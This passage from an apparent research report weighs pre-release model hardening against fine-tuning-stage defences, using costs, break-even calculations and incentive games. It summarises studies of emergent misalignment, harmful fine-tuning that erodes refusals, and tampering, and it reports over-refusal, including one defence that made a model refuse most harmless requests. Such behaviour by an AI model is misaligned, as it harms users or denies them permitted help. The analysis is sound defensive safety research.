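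Inoculation and the random helpful examples did not interfere with learning. But the test used ordinary mathematics problems, so it doesn't show whether they would prevent misalignment in reinforcement learning. Inoculation worked much better on the 32B model than on the 7B one, perhaps because the larger model understood the instruction better.

The KL penalty can stop customers from teaching a model unusual tasks. When Kaczér and colleagues taught the 7B model arithmetic with the meanings of + and × swapped, it reached 30% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning and 0% with the penalty. On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the penalty slightly improved accuracy. A provider could apply the penalty by default but would need to let some customers turn it off.

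They prefer the selected examples overall, because these prevented most of the misalignment without blocking what the customer wanted to teach. To choose them, a provider first trains a few misaligned models on data unlike the customer's. It then scores each candidate example *d* by

$$s_d=\frac{\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{misaligned}}(d)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{released}}(d)}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{released}}(d)+\varepsilon}$$

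where 𝓛 is the average loss per token on the answer, and the small number ε stops very low losses from distorting the score. High-scoring answers come naturally to the released model and much less so to the misaligned ones. The team also removed refusals from the selection, because they made the model's answers to ordinary questions less coherent. This fits the earlier finding by Bakman and colleagues that good advice on the relevant subject helped where general safety examples didn't.

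Stopping earlier may be enough for some fine-tuning jobs. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, and it appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning its task. With medical training data, stopping early avoided the spread of untruthful answers in 67% of cases. Refusals can weaken much sooner, as Llama's did on SAMSum, mostly in the first ten steps. Stopping early would have done little to preserve them, and a ten-step warmup seems unlikely to prevent misalignment that appears near the end.

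### Does the ranking of methods carry over?

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the training method that damaged safety most differed from the one that restored it best. They fine-tuned four released models on harmful data, using six training methods. They then tried to repair two of them, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, with the same six methods. Three classifiers voted on whether each answer to 1,900 unsafe questions was safe.

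ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) did the most damage and was the only method that worked against Gemma 2. It trains a model to imitate preferred answers and, at the same time, to favour them over rejected ones. DPO, which only compares the two answers, was generally best at repair. Repairing with DPO noticeably lowered Llama 3.1's average score on four general benchmarks but hardly changed Gemma 2's.

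Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method learns from. Imitating particular answers is a good way to install a specific harmful habit, but it can also make a model copy the surface wording of safety data. Comparing answers may teach a more general preference for the safer one. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers used different data for the harmful training and the repair. The harmful data set paired distinctive answers with formulaic refusals, while the repair data contained more varied comparisons, so the data could account for part of the reversal.

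This evidence isn't enough for a provider to adopt DPO as its standard repair. DPO was not the best repair for models damaged by LoRA or its lower-memory variant QLoRA, and the tutoring firm would probably use LoRA. Some repairs also made Gemma 2 less safe when the earlier harmful training had barely affected it, so the provider should test a customer's model before repairing it.

Repairs may work less well when repeated. When Zhang and colleagues alternated harmful training and repair for five rounds on Llama 3.1, the score after each repair tended to get worse, and general ability declined modestly. Harmful training also became less effective over the rounds. A customer that retunes every day wouldn't normally train on openly harmful data, but its provider might still do better to start each job from a clean copy of the released model than to keep repairing the same one.

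The internal structure of refusals tentatively supports the idea that the training method itself matters. Researchers trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B on identical requests, changing only the training method. They then looked for the direction in each model's internal activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO produced similar directions, while supervised fine-tuning with written-out reasoning produced a different one in all three models. The similarity fits Zhang and colleagues' view that ORPO relies partly on imitation. But the researchers didn't test DPO or fine-tune the models again afterwards, so the experiment can't explain why DPO was better at repair.

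More direct comparisons also show the ranking of defences changing. Recovery examples beat the constrained loss on SAMSum but did much worse than it on harmful data. In *SafeTuneBed*, Vaccine and Lisa swapped ranks when the customer's data became more harmful. With standard decoding, Sam and colleagues' best starting point for safety data moved earlier after mathematics training. Rankings from another stage can therefore help a developer choose which defences to test first, but they are not a sufficient basis for deciding which to buy.

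### Does a score at release predict the score after fine-tuning?

A release score can show differences between versions of the same model, but fine-tuning may erase even large ones. In Hsiung and colleagues' experiments, Alpaca training erased the advantage from the first 1,000 safety examples but not the much smaller advantage from the last ones.

Scores near zero at release are the least helpful for predicting safety after fine-tuning. Maini and colleagues' standard and safety-pretrained models looked equally safe until they were trained on GSM8K, after which their safety differed. The effect of using similar or dissimilar safety data also wasn't visible at release.

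Release scores can also mislead a developer choosing between model families. In Qi, Panda and colleagues' tests, SAMSum training without a defence raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's score from 1.5% to 23.4%, while Gemma-1.1-7B-IT's rose only from 1.8% to 2.0%. The team used a learning rate four times as high for Llama, which may explain much of the gap. If so, a customer's choice of learning rate could matter far more than any difference in release scores.

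A model's initial safety score is of little use in predicting how safe it will be after training on harmful data. Zhang and colleagues tested four models that varied widely in safety at first, but those whose safeguards failed ended up with similar weaknesses. Gemma 2 was a partial exception, since it started out very safe and resisted every method except ORPO. Ordinary safety training does not predictably make a model harder to tamper with either. In *TamperBench*, it seemed to make the Qwen3 models more resistant to tampering and the Llama 3 models less so.

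A harder test at release might be more informative. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat did much worse than the version with recovery training, both when an answer began with five harmful tokens (42.1% against 2.8%) and after SAMSum training (23.4% against 2.1%). However, the released Gemma model was also vulnerable to harmful openings, and SAMSum training barely reduced its safety. The test may therefore help compare versions of one model, but it's a doubtful way to choose between model families.

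The safest way to predict how a model will score after fine-tuning is to fine-tune it. The developer could run a few typical customer jobs on each candidate release, at both an ordinary and a high learning rate. Llama's early losses on SAMSum suggest that even a ten-step trial could expose weak refusals. Emergent misalignment tends to appear later, so at least one trial should run as long as a real customer's job.

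## What does each stage cost, and how could a developer calculate the division?

A developer can learn from trial jobs what each safety measure achieves, but to divide a budget it also needs to know what each one costs. Hardening a model before release costs the same however many customers fine-tune it, while most later defences add a cost for every fine-tuning job. According to *Targeted Vaccine*, this is why alignment-stage defences are becoming the mainstream choice, even though many have proved fragile.

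### What hardening adds to safety training

Each step of ordinary supervised safety training takes one forward-backward pass, which runs a batch of examples through the model and then calculates the gradient. Vaccine takes two passes per step and Booster takes three. The combination that Akram and colleagues tested takes about four.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) also counts passes, because the count doesn't depend on the model or the hardware, but the count leaves out memory and the number of steps. Measured times agree with the count for Vaccine. In the *Antidote* experiments, Huang and colleagues measured 0.92 hours and 35 GB of memory for ordinary safety training on one H100 GPU, and 1.84 hours and 56 GB for Vaccine. RepNoise took 1.97 hours and 75 GB, so it would need a larger, more expensive GPU.

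Tamper-resistance training can take even more compute per pass through the data, because it simulates whole attacks. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) reports training times for an open-weight image model on one consumer GPU. Basic protective training took about 35 hours for 80 passes, and tamper-resistance training took about 36 hours for 20. These figures exclude earlier exploratory runs.

### What later defences add to each job

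Tan and colleagues measured the extra GPU-hours that several defences add to one fine-tuning job. Without a defence, the job took 14.5 GPU-hours for a model with 7 billion parameters and 19.5 for one with 9 billion. Panacea calculates a safety correction while the customer's model trains and applies it afterwards. The last column shows the extra GPU-hours for the 7B model divided by the average drop in harmfulness score after training on Alpaca.

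| Defence | Extra GPU-hours, 7B | Extra GPU-hours, 9B | GPU-minutes per point of harmfulness removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-realign | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Lisa | 2.2 | 3.1 | 6 |
| Panacea | 33.8 | 46.1 | 136 |

Lisa's extra compute grows with the length of the job, while Q-realign's depends mainly on the size of the model. At these rates, Lisa uses less compute for jobs shorter than about nine GPU-hours, which probably include fine-tuning on the tutoring firm's 3,000 transcripts. But Q-realign also does the quantization that many providers would do anyway, so it may add less than 1.4 hours.

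Lisa's overhead also varies between studies. Lisa added about 15% to training time in Tan's test but only 3% in the *Antidote* experiments (0.80 hours against 0.78). A provider should time a defence on its own system before relying on either figure.

Adding safety examples increases training compute roughly in proportion to their number, as Kaczér and colleagues note, so 5% more data means about 5% more compute. Some methods add even less compute. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) compares the customer's examples under two reference models, one trained on harmful data. Preparing about 8,000 mathematics problems this way took 52 seconds on four H200 GPUs, or about three and a half GPU-minutes.

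### A break-even example

Suppose ordinary safety training takes 700 GPU-hours. The number is only an illustration, but the scale is reasonable, since *Token Buncher* (2025) puts instruction tuning of standard open models at 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours. If hardening takes four passes per step instead of one, it adds 2,100 GPU-hours. Dividing by Q-realign's 1.4 hours per job gives the number of jobs at which the two cost the same:

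$$n=\frac{(4-1)\times 700}{1.4}=1{,}500$$

Thirty customers that retune every week would run more than 1,500 jobs in a year. A developer that expects 6,000 jobs would use 8,400 GPU-hours on repairs, four times as many as hardening takes. The calculation treats all GPU-hours as equal, although some GPUs cost much more than others.

The answer changes greatly with the assumptions.

| Hardening | Later defence | Break-even |
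|---|---|---|
| All safety training | Q-realign on every job | 1,500 jobs |
| All safety training | Lisa on jobs of 14.5 GPU-hours | about 950 jobs |
| All safety training | Lisa on jobs of 1 GPU-hour | about 14,000 jobs |
| Last tenth of safety training | Q-realign on every job | 150 jobs |
| All safety training | Test every job for 0.1 GPU-hours, then use Q-realign on the 10% that fail | 8,750 jobs |

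The last two rows show how a developer could make either stage much cheaper. It could harden the model in a short final round instead of throughout safety training, although it would need to check that this gives enough protection. A provider that tests every finished model can repair only those that need it.

The *Antidote* timings give far lower break-even points. Vaccine adds 0.92 hours, which is about as much as LDIFS adds over two jobs, Antidote over 23 or Lisa over 46. These numbers are low because the team's safety training took only about as long as one customer's job. A commercial developer's safety training is much larger than a typical customer's job, so the developer needs many more customers to justify hardening on computing time alone. The developer also has to repeat the hardening for each new model, and jobs on the old model don't count towards the new one's break-even point.

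### Equal cost does not buy equal protection

In the example, hardening and repair cost the same at 1,500 jobs, but one may protect far better than the other. In the *Antidote* experiments on film reviews, Vaccine doubled the time for safety training but did not lower the average harmfulness score, which was 73.7%, compared with 73.5% for ordinary training. Lisa added about a minute per job and lowered the score to 63.8%.

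Vaccine did much better in the *Targeted Vaccine* tests, where it lowered the average score from 39.5% to 28.0%. The customer's training there was gentler, with a fifth as many examples and a tenth of the learning rate. The same kind of hardening can therefore lower the score by 11.5 points or not at all, depending on how customers train the model after the developer has paid for the hardening.

Later defences that take similar time to run can also give very different protection. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) timed five of them on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and all took between 2.7 and 3.2 seconds per training step.

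| Defence | Seconds per step | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa | 2.71 | 1.5% | 21.2% |
| SafeDelta | 2.73 | 4.0% | 14.8% |
| AsFT | 2.87 | 87.0% | 12.8% |
| Safety-data mixing | 2.98 | 0.5% | 56.0% |
| Lookahead | 3.16 | 1.0% | 7.6% |

Lookahead, the paper's own method, checks safety on a preview of the updated model as well as on the current one. It was the slowest per step, but the methods differed far less in speed than in safety and over-refusal. Mixing in safety data gave the lowest attack success rate, but the resulting model refused more than half of the harmless requests in the over-refusal test. A provider that chose by compute use, or by attack success alone, could easily pick the wrong method.

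### Data, staff and lost capability

No AI developer seems to have published what it spends on safety at each stage. The available figures are mostly GPU-hours from research on small models, and even these are often incomplete. *A Few Steps Further* gives no total for its main experiment because the recorded times leave out some of the work of building the defences, generating answers and judging them. The team tested 2,016 saved models on 1,000 harmful prompts each, producing about two million answers to judge. A developer that takes testing seriously could easily spend more on it than on the defence itself.

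The stages share some data costs. A developer can use the same harmful questions and refusals for safety training, for mixing into customers' fine-tuning jobs and for repair, so it shouldn't charge the whole purchase to one stage. But Huang and colleagues point out in their survey that the amount of safety data needed for mixing grows with the amount of customer data.

Staff can cost far more than compute. The classifier that Huang and colleagues checked wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless examples, a rate that would produce about 109 false alarms in 3,000 clean transcripts. If an employee spends 30 seconds on each, the review takes 55 minutes and costs about $36 at $40 an hour, while 1.4 GPU-hours at $3 an hour cost $4.20. Over 1,500 jobs, the reviews would cost about $55,000, while the compute for hardening in the earlier example would cost $6,300. The provider could delete every flagged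 transcript without reading it, but the tutoring firm would lose about 109 good lessons.

Hardening also takes staff time, because someone has to choose the settings and check the results. A month of an engineer's work could easily cost more than the $6,300 of compute.

The largest cost of hardening may be the revenue a developer loses because the model is less capable. *Targeted Vaccine* lowered average accuracy on film reviews from 94.4% to 92.0%, and TAR's losses on harder questions were far worse. Suppose a developer earns $10 million a year from customers who use the released model as it is. If hardening makes the model slightly worse and drives away 1% of that revenue, the developer loses $100,000 a year, about 16 times the cost of the compute.

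### Where should the next dollar go?

A developer can combine these costs with test results by estimating the harm that remains after each possible division. Let *x* be spending before release and *y* spending on later stages, with *x* + *y* equal to the budget. Expected harm is then

$$H(x,y)=\sum_g n_g\,q_g\,h_g(x,y)\,d_g$$

where *g* stands for a group of customers, such as benign or careless ones. For each group, *n* is the number of fine-tuned models, *q* the number of harmful requests each one receives, *h* the harmfulness score and *d* the average damage from an unsafe answer. The last factor matters because help with a weapon is far worse than a cruel joke, and a harmfulness score counts them equally.

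Harm is lowest when the last dollar at each stage prevents the same amount of it:

$$-\frac{\partial H}{\partial x}=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial y}$$

If the two sides differ, the developer can reduce harm without spending more, by moving money to the stage where a dollar prevents more.

For example, if 6,000 fine-tuned models each receive 500 harmful requests, they receive three million in total, so each point of harmfulness means 30,000 unsafe answers. Suppose another $10,000 would lower the score by 0.5 points if spent before release, or by 0.8 points if spent on later defences. The first option would prevent 15,000 unsafe answers and the second 24,000, so the developer should move pre-release spending to later defences until further moves no longer help. If later defences still prevent more unsafe answers per dollar after all optional pre-release spending has been moved, the developer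 should pay only for its ordinary refusal training before release.

The rule can mislead a developer that tests only a small increase in spending. In Hsiung and colleagues' Alpaca experiments, a developer that tested only the first 1,000 safety examples would have concluded that further spending would not help and stopped too early. The developer should therefore test several widely spaced levels of spending at each stage.

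### When the gains add up

The rule gives a simple answer if the gains from the two stages add up and each stage has diminishing returns. Let *a* be the points of harmfulness that pre-release spending removes, and *b* the points that later spending removes. Suppose they cost *c*₀*a*² and *c*₁*b*², so that doubling the gain at either stage costs four times as much. One more point then costs about 2*c*₀*a* before release and 2*c*₁*b* later. The best division makes these equal:

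$$c_0a=c_1b$$

and the pre-release share of spending is

$$\frac{c_0a^2}{c_0a^2+c_1b^2}=\frac{c_1}{c_0+c_1}$$

If *c*₀ is 1 and *c*₁ is 3, the developer should spend 75% of its budget before release, whatever the budget's size. With costs in thousands of dollars and a budget of $12,000, it would spend $9,000 to remove three points before release and $3,000 to remove one point later.

A small error in the division makes little difference. Splitting the $12,000 evenly would remove 3.86 points instead of 4, while spending it all before release would remove 3.46. A developer with rough cost estimates can therefore get close to the best result, provided that the gains from the two stages add together.

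The number of jobs matters more. Since the developer pays for later defences on each job, *c*₁ is roughly proportional to the number of jobs. If *c*₁ is 3 at 6,000 jobs, it would be 1 at 2,000 jobs, giving a pre-release share of 50%, and 9 at 18,000 jobs, giving a share of 90%.

### When each stage makes the other more valuable

The gains might multiply instead. Let *s* be the share of harmful requests that the released model handles safely, and *r* the fraction of that safety that survives fine-tuning. Final safety is then

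$$S=s\times r$$

Raising *r* by 0.1 adds nine percentage points of safety if *s* is 0.9, but only five if *s* is 0.5. A later defence is therefore worth more when the released model is safer. Making the released model safer is also worth more when fine-tuning removes less of that safety.

With costs of *c*₀*s*² and *c*₁*r*², the marginal rule gives

$$\frac{r}{2c_0s}=\frac{s}{2c_1r}\quad\Rightarrow\quad c_0s^2=c_1r^2$$

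so the developer should spend half the budget at each stage, whatever *c*₀ and *c*₁ are. With the same costs as before, the pre-release share falls from 75% to 50%.

This holds only while *s* and *r* are below 1. Most commercial models already refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests at release. If *s* is 0.97 and *r* is 0.7, raising *s* to 1 would add only about two points of final safety, while raising *r* to 0.8 would add almost ten. The developer should then work on retention, and can do some of that work before release, since an alignment-stage defence is meant to raise *r*.

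### Which form fits the evidence?

For benign data, the additive form fits better. In the multiplicative form, final safety with both measures should equal

$$\frac{S_{\text{data only}}\times S_{\text{defence only}}}{S_{\text{neither}}}$$

For Hsiung and colleagues' models trained on Alpaca, with Backdoor Enhanced Alignment as the later defence, this gives 67.7% × 74.0% ÷ 44.7%, or 112%. The same calculation gives 104% to 131% for their other three benign comparisons. No model can handle more than 100% of requests safely, so the two measures can't have reinforced each other this strongly.

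Even the additive form overstates the combined benefit of refusal training and ordinary safety examples, because the two overlap. When two measures overlap, spending on one makes the other less valuable, so a developer has more reason to concentrate on the cheaper one.

With harmful data, the problem looks more like lost retention. *Targeted Vaccine* compared Llama-2-7B models with and without prior safety training after both were fine-tuned on film reviews. The table shows how harmfulness scores change as the share of harmful examples rises.

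| Harmful share of customer's data | No safety training | Ordinary safety training | Targeted Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.7% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 79.4% | 14.4% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 79.8% | 30.9% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 82.2% | 71.9% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 81.0% | 79.2% | 48.3% |

The fraction retained works better when applied to the advantage that safety training provides. A simple product of *s* and *r* doesn't fit these numbers, because even the model without safety training handled about a fifth of the requests safely after harmful fine-tuning. With clean data, ordinary safety training gave an advantage of about 70 points. The model kept 70% of that advantage when 10% of the data was harmful, 15% when 20% was, and only 3% when 40% was.

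A developer has to improve retention to fix that, because adding a little more ordinary refusal training won't help when almost none of its advantage remains at the highest harmful share. Targeted Vaccine kept 47% of its advantage at the same share, but the test was mild, and the method gave little protection against harder attacks in *TamperBench*.

Hsiung and colleagues' tests on openly harmful examples didn't show the two stages reinforcing each other either. So a developer can use the additive form as a first estimate for its benign customers. For customers with harmful data, the developer should measure how much safety each defence retains and not assume any bonus from combining them.

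### Three developers

A developer that hosts all its customers' fine-tuning can spend at every stage and see the results. Suppose it starts with the costs in the additive example, where *c*₁ is 3 and the pre-release share is 75%. If it tests every finished model and repairs only those that fail, *c*₁ might fall to 1 and the pre-release share to 50%. For the tutoring firm's clean transcripts, the developer might use a cheap safety mix, test the model, and repair it only if the test shows a problem. It can spend more on a customer whose data a filter has flagged. It can't adjust hardening for each customer, because they all start from the same released model.

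This developer should also measure the benefit of extra refusal data with its later defences switched on, because those defences removed much of that benefit in Hsiung and colleagues' Alpaca tests.

An open-weight developer can publish a fine-tuning defence, but only some customers will use it. If a fraction *u* of them do, the total gain is *a* + *ub*, and the pre-release share becomes

$$\frac{c_1}{c_1+u^2c_0}$$

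The developer pays once to write the tool, and customers pay to run it, so *c*₁ no longer grows with the number of jobs. If *c*₀ and *c*₁ are equal and one customer in five uses the tool, the developer should spend about 96% of the safety budget before release.

Even with that large share, the spending may not stop deliberate misuse. Someone who removes the safeguards also pays only once, as *Beyond User-Side Defenses* notes for image models, and can reuse the altered model as often as they like. The developer should assume that hardening only slightly reduces harm from deliberate misusers, unless its own attack tests show otherwise. The case for spending on hardening then rests mainly on reducing harm from benign and careless customers. If the developer is about to train a new model anyway, filtering narrow areas of dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining text may be a better use of the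 money.

If a developer offers both hosting and open weights, its pre-release spending helps both groups of customers, while its later defences help only the hosted ones. Let *q* be the hosted share of all fine-tuning jobs, and suppose an unsafe answer does equal damage in either group. The total gain is then *a* + *qb*. Since the developer pays for later defences only on hosted jobs, *c*₁ falls from 3 to 3*q*. With *c*₀ still at 1, the pre-release share is

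$$\frac{3}{3+q}$$

This is 75% if all the jobs are hosted and about 86% if half are.

The developer could also prepare two versions of the model, hardening the open-weight version and relying only on later defences for the hosted one. Hardening would take the same amount of compute as before, and hosted customers would avoid the loss of capability. But the developer would have two models to test and maintain, so this makes sense only if hardening noticeably reduces capability.

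## How do customers' incentives and legal duties change the developer's choice?

The calculations so far assumed that one decision-maker divides the whole budget. In practice, the tutoring firm decides how much to spend on its own tutor's safety, and its decision depends on what the developer has already done. The developer may therefore spend less if it expects the firm to make up the difference.

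*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models the relationship between developer and customer as a game about a model's performance. The two first agree how to split the finished product's revenue. The developer then builds a general model, and the customer decides whether to improve it further. Each pays for its own work. In one example, the developer gets 80% of the revenue and brings performance to 21, and the customer raises it to 25. If the product earns 25, the developer receives 20 and the customer 5.

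A developer that could dictate how revenue is split might still leave the customer a good share, because a customer with no share has no reason to improve anything. In a version where each further improvement costs more than the last and the customer can do the work at half the developer's cost, the developer would choose to take only two thirds of the revenue.

### Contributors, free-riders and abstainers

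Laufer and colleagues divide customers into contributors, who improve the model before selling it, free-riders, who sell it as it is, and abstainers, who turn down the deal. For most customers, two conditions settle which group they belong to:

$$(1-\delta)\,r(\alpha_0)>\phi(\alpha_0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-\delta)\,r'(\alpha_0)>\phi'(\alpha_0)$$

Here α₀ is the performance of the model the customer receives, *r* is the revenue at that performance, δ is the developer's share and φ is the customer's cost. The dashes mark the effect of a small improvement. A customer that meets the first condition can profit without further work. One that meets the second would earn more from a little extra work than the work costs.

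Suppose the tutoring firm would keep $40,000 a year from an unimproved tutor and has $10,000 in fixed costs. The $40,000 exceeds the fixed costs, so the firm meets the first condition and enters the market. If another $1,000 of work would bring in $1,500, the firm is a contributor. If it would bring in only $500, the firm is a free-rider. A customer that meets neither condition abstains. A customer that meets only the second must work out whether any amount of improvement would make the product profitable.

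The same firm can contribute to performance while free-riding on safety. Schools can easily see whether a tutor explains fractions well, but they may never find out how it answers a dangerous question.

### Adding safety to the game

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, extended the game to safety and added a regulator that can set a minimum level, or floor, for either firm. In the simplest version, revenue depends only on safety. Let β₀ be the safety of the developer's released model and β₁ its safety after the customer has worked on it. Each unit of final safety earns *r*, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ determine how expensive safety work is for the developer and the customer. Their payoffs are

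$$U_{\text{developer}}=\delta r\beta_1-c_0\beta_0^2$$

$$U_{\text{customer}}=(1-\delta)r\beta_1-c_1(\beta_1-\beta_0)^2$$

The solution starts with the last move. The customer takes β₀ as given and adds safety until the next bit would cost as much as it earns, which happens when (1 − δ)*r* = 2*c*₁(β₁ − β₀). So

$$\beta_1=\beta_0+\frac{(1-\delta)r}{2c_1}$$

The customer adds the same amount whatever the developer has done, so each unit of β₀ raises final safety by one unit. The developer therefore stops when δ*r* = 2*c*₀β₀, or

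$$\beta_0=\frac{\delta r}{2c_0}$$

If *c*₀, *c*₁ and *r* all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue evenly, the developer raises safety to 0.25 and the customer adds another 0.25, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.5. Each firm earns 0.25 and spends 0.0625, for a payoff of 0.1875.

With these cost formulas, the first small improvement in safety costs almost nothing, so every customer with a share of the revenue contributes something. Customers would contribute nothing only if even that first improvement had a real cost.

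### How a weak rule can backfire

Suppose a regulator requires customers' products to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 they already reach, and places no requirement on the developer. The developer can now do nothing and leave the customer to reach 0.49 alone. The customer earns 0.245 and spends 0.2401, so it barely stays in the market. The developer's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

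With an even split, any customer-only floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. The lowest of these floors reduce final safety the most, by almost a quarter. If the floor is below 0.375, the developer earns more by ignoring the rule and investing as before.

The developer's complete withdrawal depends on the revenue split staying at one half. In their proof, Laufer and colleagues let the firms renegotiate the split after the regulator announces the floor of 0.49, and the firms choose the one with the highest combined payoff. The developer then takes 351/400 of the revenue (about 88%) and invests 0.245, only slightly less than before. Final safety is still 0.49, but the customer makes no profit. The rule still backfires, but it now mostly moves money from the customer to the developer.

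They also proved that for any revenue split that gives both firms a share, some safety floor just below the unregulated level makes the product less safe. The effect grows with the developer's share. In an example with three customers, where the firms invested in both performance and safety, a floor of 1.2 on the customers alone lowered safety for two of them. In other versions that included performance, a floor on the customer alone led the developer to invest only in performance and leave safety to the customer.

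### Rules that help both firms

Without rules, the developer and the customer each pay the full cost of their own safety work but get only half of the revenue it brings in, so both do too little. They could promise each other to do more, but once the developer has invested, the customer would earn more by breaking its promise.

A legal minimum for both firms solves this problem. If the developer must bring safety to 0.5 and the customer must bring it to 1, each firm adds 0.5. Each earns 0.5 and spends 0.25, so each firm's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. A single owner of both firms would choose the same safety levels.

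The table compares the possible rules, with revenue split evenly in every case. Laufer and colleagues did not work through a customer floor of 1 or a floor on the developer alone, so the figures for those cases were calculated using the same formulas.

| Rule | β₀ | β₁ | Developer's payoff | Customer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Customer floor of 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
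| Customer floor of 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer floor of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Floors of 0.5 and 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strong floor on the customer alone also brings safety to 1, but the developer does just enough to stop the customer from leaving and takes all the profit. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the gains from regulating both firms may explain why some companies call for regulation. Such calls may warrant some caution, because the developer in the table earns most from a strict rule that binds only its customers.

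The floors on both firms could go higher without making either firm worse off than with no rules. With floors of 0.75 and 1.5, each firm's payoff returns to its unregulated level of 0.1875, while final safety is three times its unregulated level.

### Safety tools as a cut in the customer's costs: the author's own extension

Laufer and colleagues' game doesn't include safety tools such as automatic repair or ready-made safety examples. This report extends the game by treating a tool as a cut in *c*₁, because it lets the customer add the same safety for less. A cheaper method of pre-release alignment is a cut in *c*₀. The other settings are unchanged, with no floors.

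| Change | β₀ | β₁ | Developer's payoff | Customer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Halve *c*₁ | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.3125 | 0.2500 |
| Halve *c*₀ | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.2500 | 0.3125 |

Halving either the customer's costs (*c*₁) or the developer's (*c*₀) raises final safety to 0.75, but the developer gains twice as much from halving the customer's, before paying for the cut. If *c*₁ falls, the customer does the extra safety work and the developer collects half of the extra revenue, but if *c*₀ falls, the developer does the extra work and its safety spending doubles from 0.0625 to 0.125. The developer would therefore pay up to 0.125 for the tool that lowers the customer's costs, but only up to 0.0625 for the cheaper pre-release method.

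This preference depends on the revenue split. The developer's payoff is

$$\frac{\delta^2r^2}{4c_0}+\frac{\delta(1-\delta)r^2}{2c_1}$$

and halving either cost doubles the term that contains it. If the two costs start out equal, the developer prefers the tool as long as it receives less than two thirds of the revenue. At 80%, halving *c*₁ adds 0.08 and halving *c*₀ adds 0.16.

The number of customers matters even more. If *n* identical customers start from the same released model, the first term grows with *n*² and the second only with *n*, because every customer benefits from the same pre-release work. With an even split and two customers, halving either *c*₀ or *c*₁ adds 0.25. With ten customers, halving *c*₀ adds 6.25 and halving *c*₁ adds only 1.25.

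The game sets no upper limit on safety, so it exaggerates this advantage for a developer with thousands of customers. Even so, the result for a single customer doesn't justify putting most of a large developer's budget into tools.

### When fine-tuning removes safety

Both papers assume that a customer can only add to what the developer has provided, whereas even harmless fine-tuning data often removes safety. One way to include this, again the author's own, is to let *k* be the fraction of β₀ that survives the customer's training. The customer then adds its own safety to what is left. The developer's best investment falls to *k*δ*r*/2*c*₀, and only the fraction *k* of that survives, so final safety is

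$$\beta_1=\frac{k^2\delta r}{2c_0}+\frac{(1-\delta)r}{2c_1}$$

If half of its investment survives, the developer invests 0.125 instead of 0.25, and only 0.0625 reaches the finished product. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.3125. Erosion therefore lowers safety both by destroying some of the developer's work and by giving the developer less reason to do it.

Erosion also strengthens the case for tools. With *k* at one half, the two cost cuts are equally valuable when the developer has eight customers rather than two. Hardening the model before release could also help, since it is meant to raise *k*.

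The customer in this version notices the lost safety and decides how much to restore. A tutoring firm that checks only its tutor's mathematics won't notice the loss, and may restore nothing even when a tool would make restoring safety cheap. A developer that hosts the fine-tuning can avoid this problem by running the tool by default.

The game also assumes that buyers pay more for a safer product. If schools can't tell which tutor is safer, *r* is close to zero and neither firm has much reason to invest in safety. The game doesn't fit deliberate misusers, who want less safety. A regulator would have to measure safety well enough to enforce a floor, but current tests sometimes rank the same two models differently.

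### When the weakest contribution decides

In the games so far, one firm's safety work can replace the other's. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian (2004) considers computer systems where this may not be possible, and compares their reliability to a city's defences. In the "total effort" case, the strength of the city's wall depends on the builders' combined work. In the "weakest link" case, it depends on the wall's lowest point. In the "best shot" case, the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

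In Hsiung and colleagues' tests on harmless data, the benefits of refusal training and marked safety examples roughly added up, as in the total-effort case. A customer that trains on harmful answers and skips every later defence is closer to the weakest-link case, because better refusals at release make little difference to its finished model.

In Varian's model, a participant with effort *x* receives *vP* − *cx*, where *P* is the probability that the system works, *v* is what the participant gains if it does, and *c* is the cost of each unit of effort. In an invented example where *P* = 1 − *e*⁻ˣ, a firm working alone would stop adding effort when reliability reaches 1 − *c*/*v*. If *c* is 1, a developer with *v* = 20 would aim for 95% reliability and a customer with *v* = 2 would aim for 50%.

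If the weakest link determines reliability, reliability will be 50%. The developer moves first and stops there because it knows the customer will go no higher. Halving the developer's costs would not change reliability, but a tool that halved the customer's costs would raise it to 75%. In this case, the developer should spend its next dollar on lowering the customer's costs.

When reliability depends on the two firms' total effort, the firm with the higher ratio of benefit to cost does all the work if both choose at the same time. If that firm moves first, it may leave the work to the other, provided their ratios are similar, and reliability is then lower. Varian's remedy is to have the firm with the lower ratio move first, but a customer can't fine-tune a model that the developer hasn't built yet.

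The two cases also call for different legal rules. When reliability depends on the firms' total effort, Varian finds that the firm with the lowest cost of prevention should face a fine equal to the losses that a failure causes the others. When reliability depends on the weakest link, both firms have to make an effort, so he recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and a firm that meets it owes nothing.

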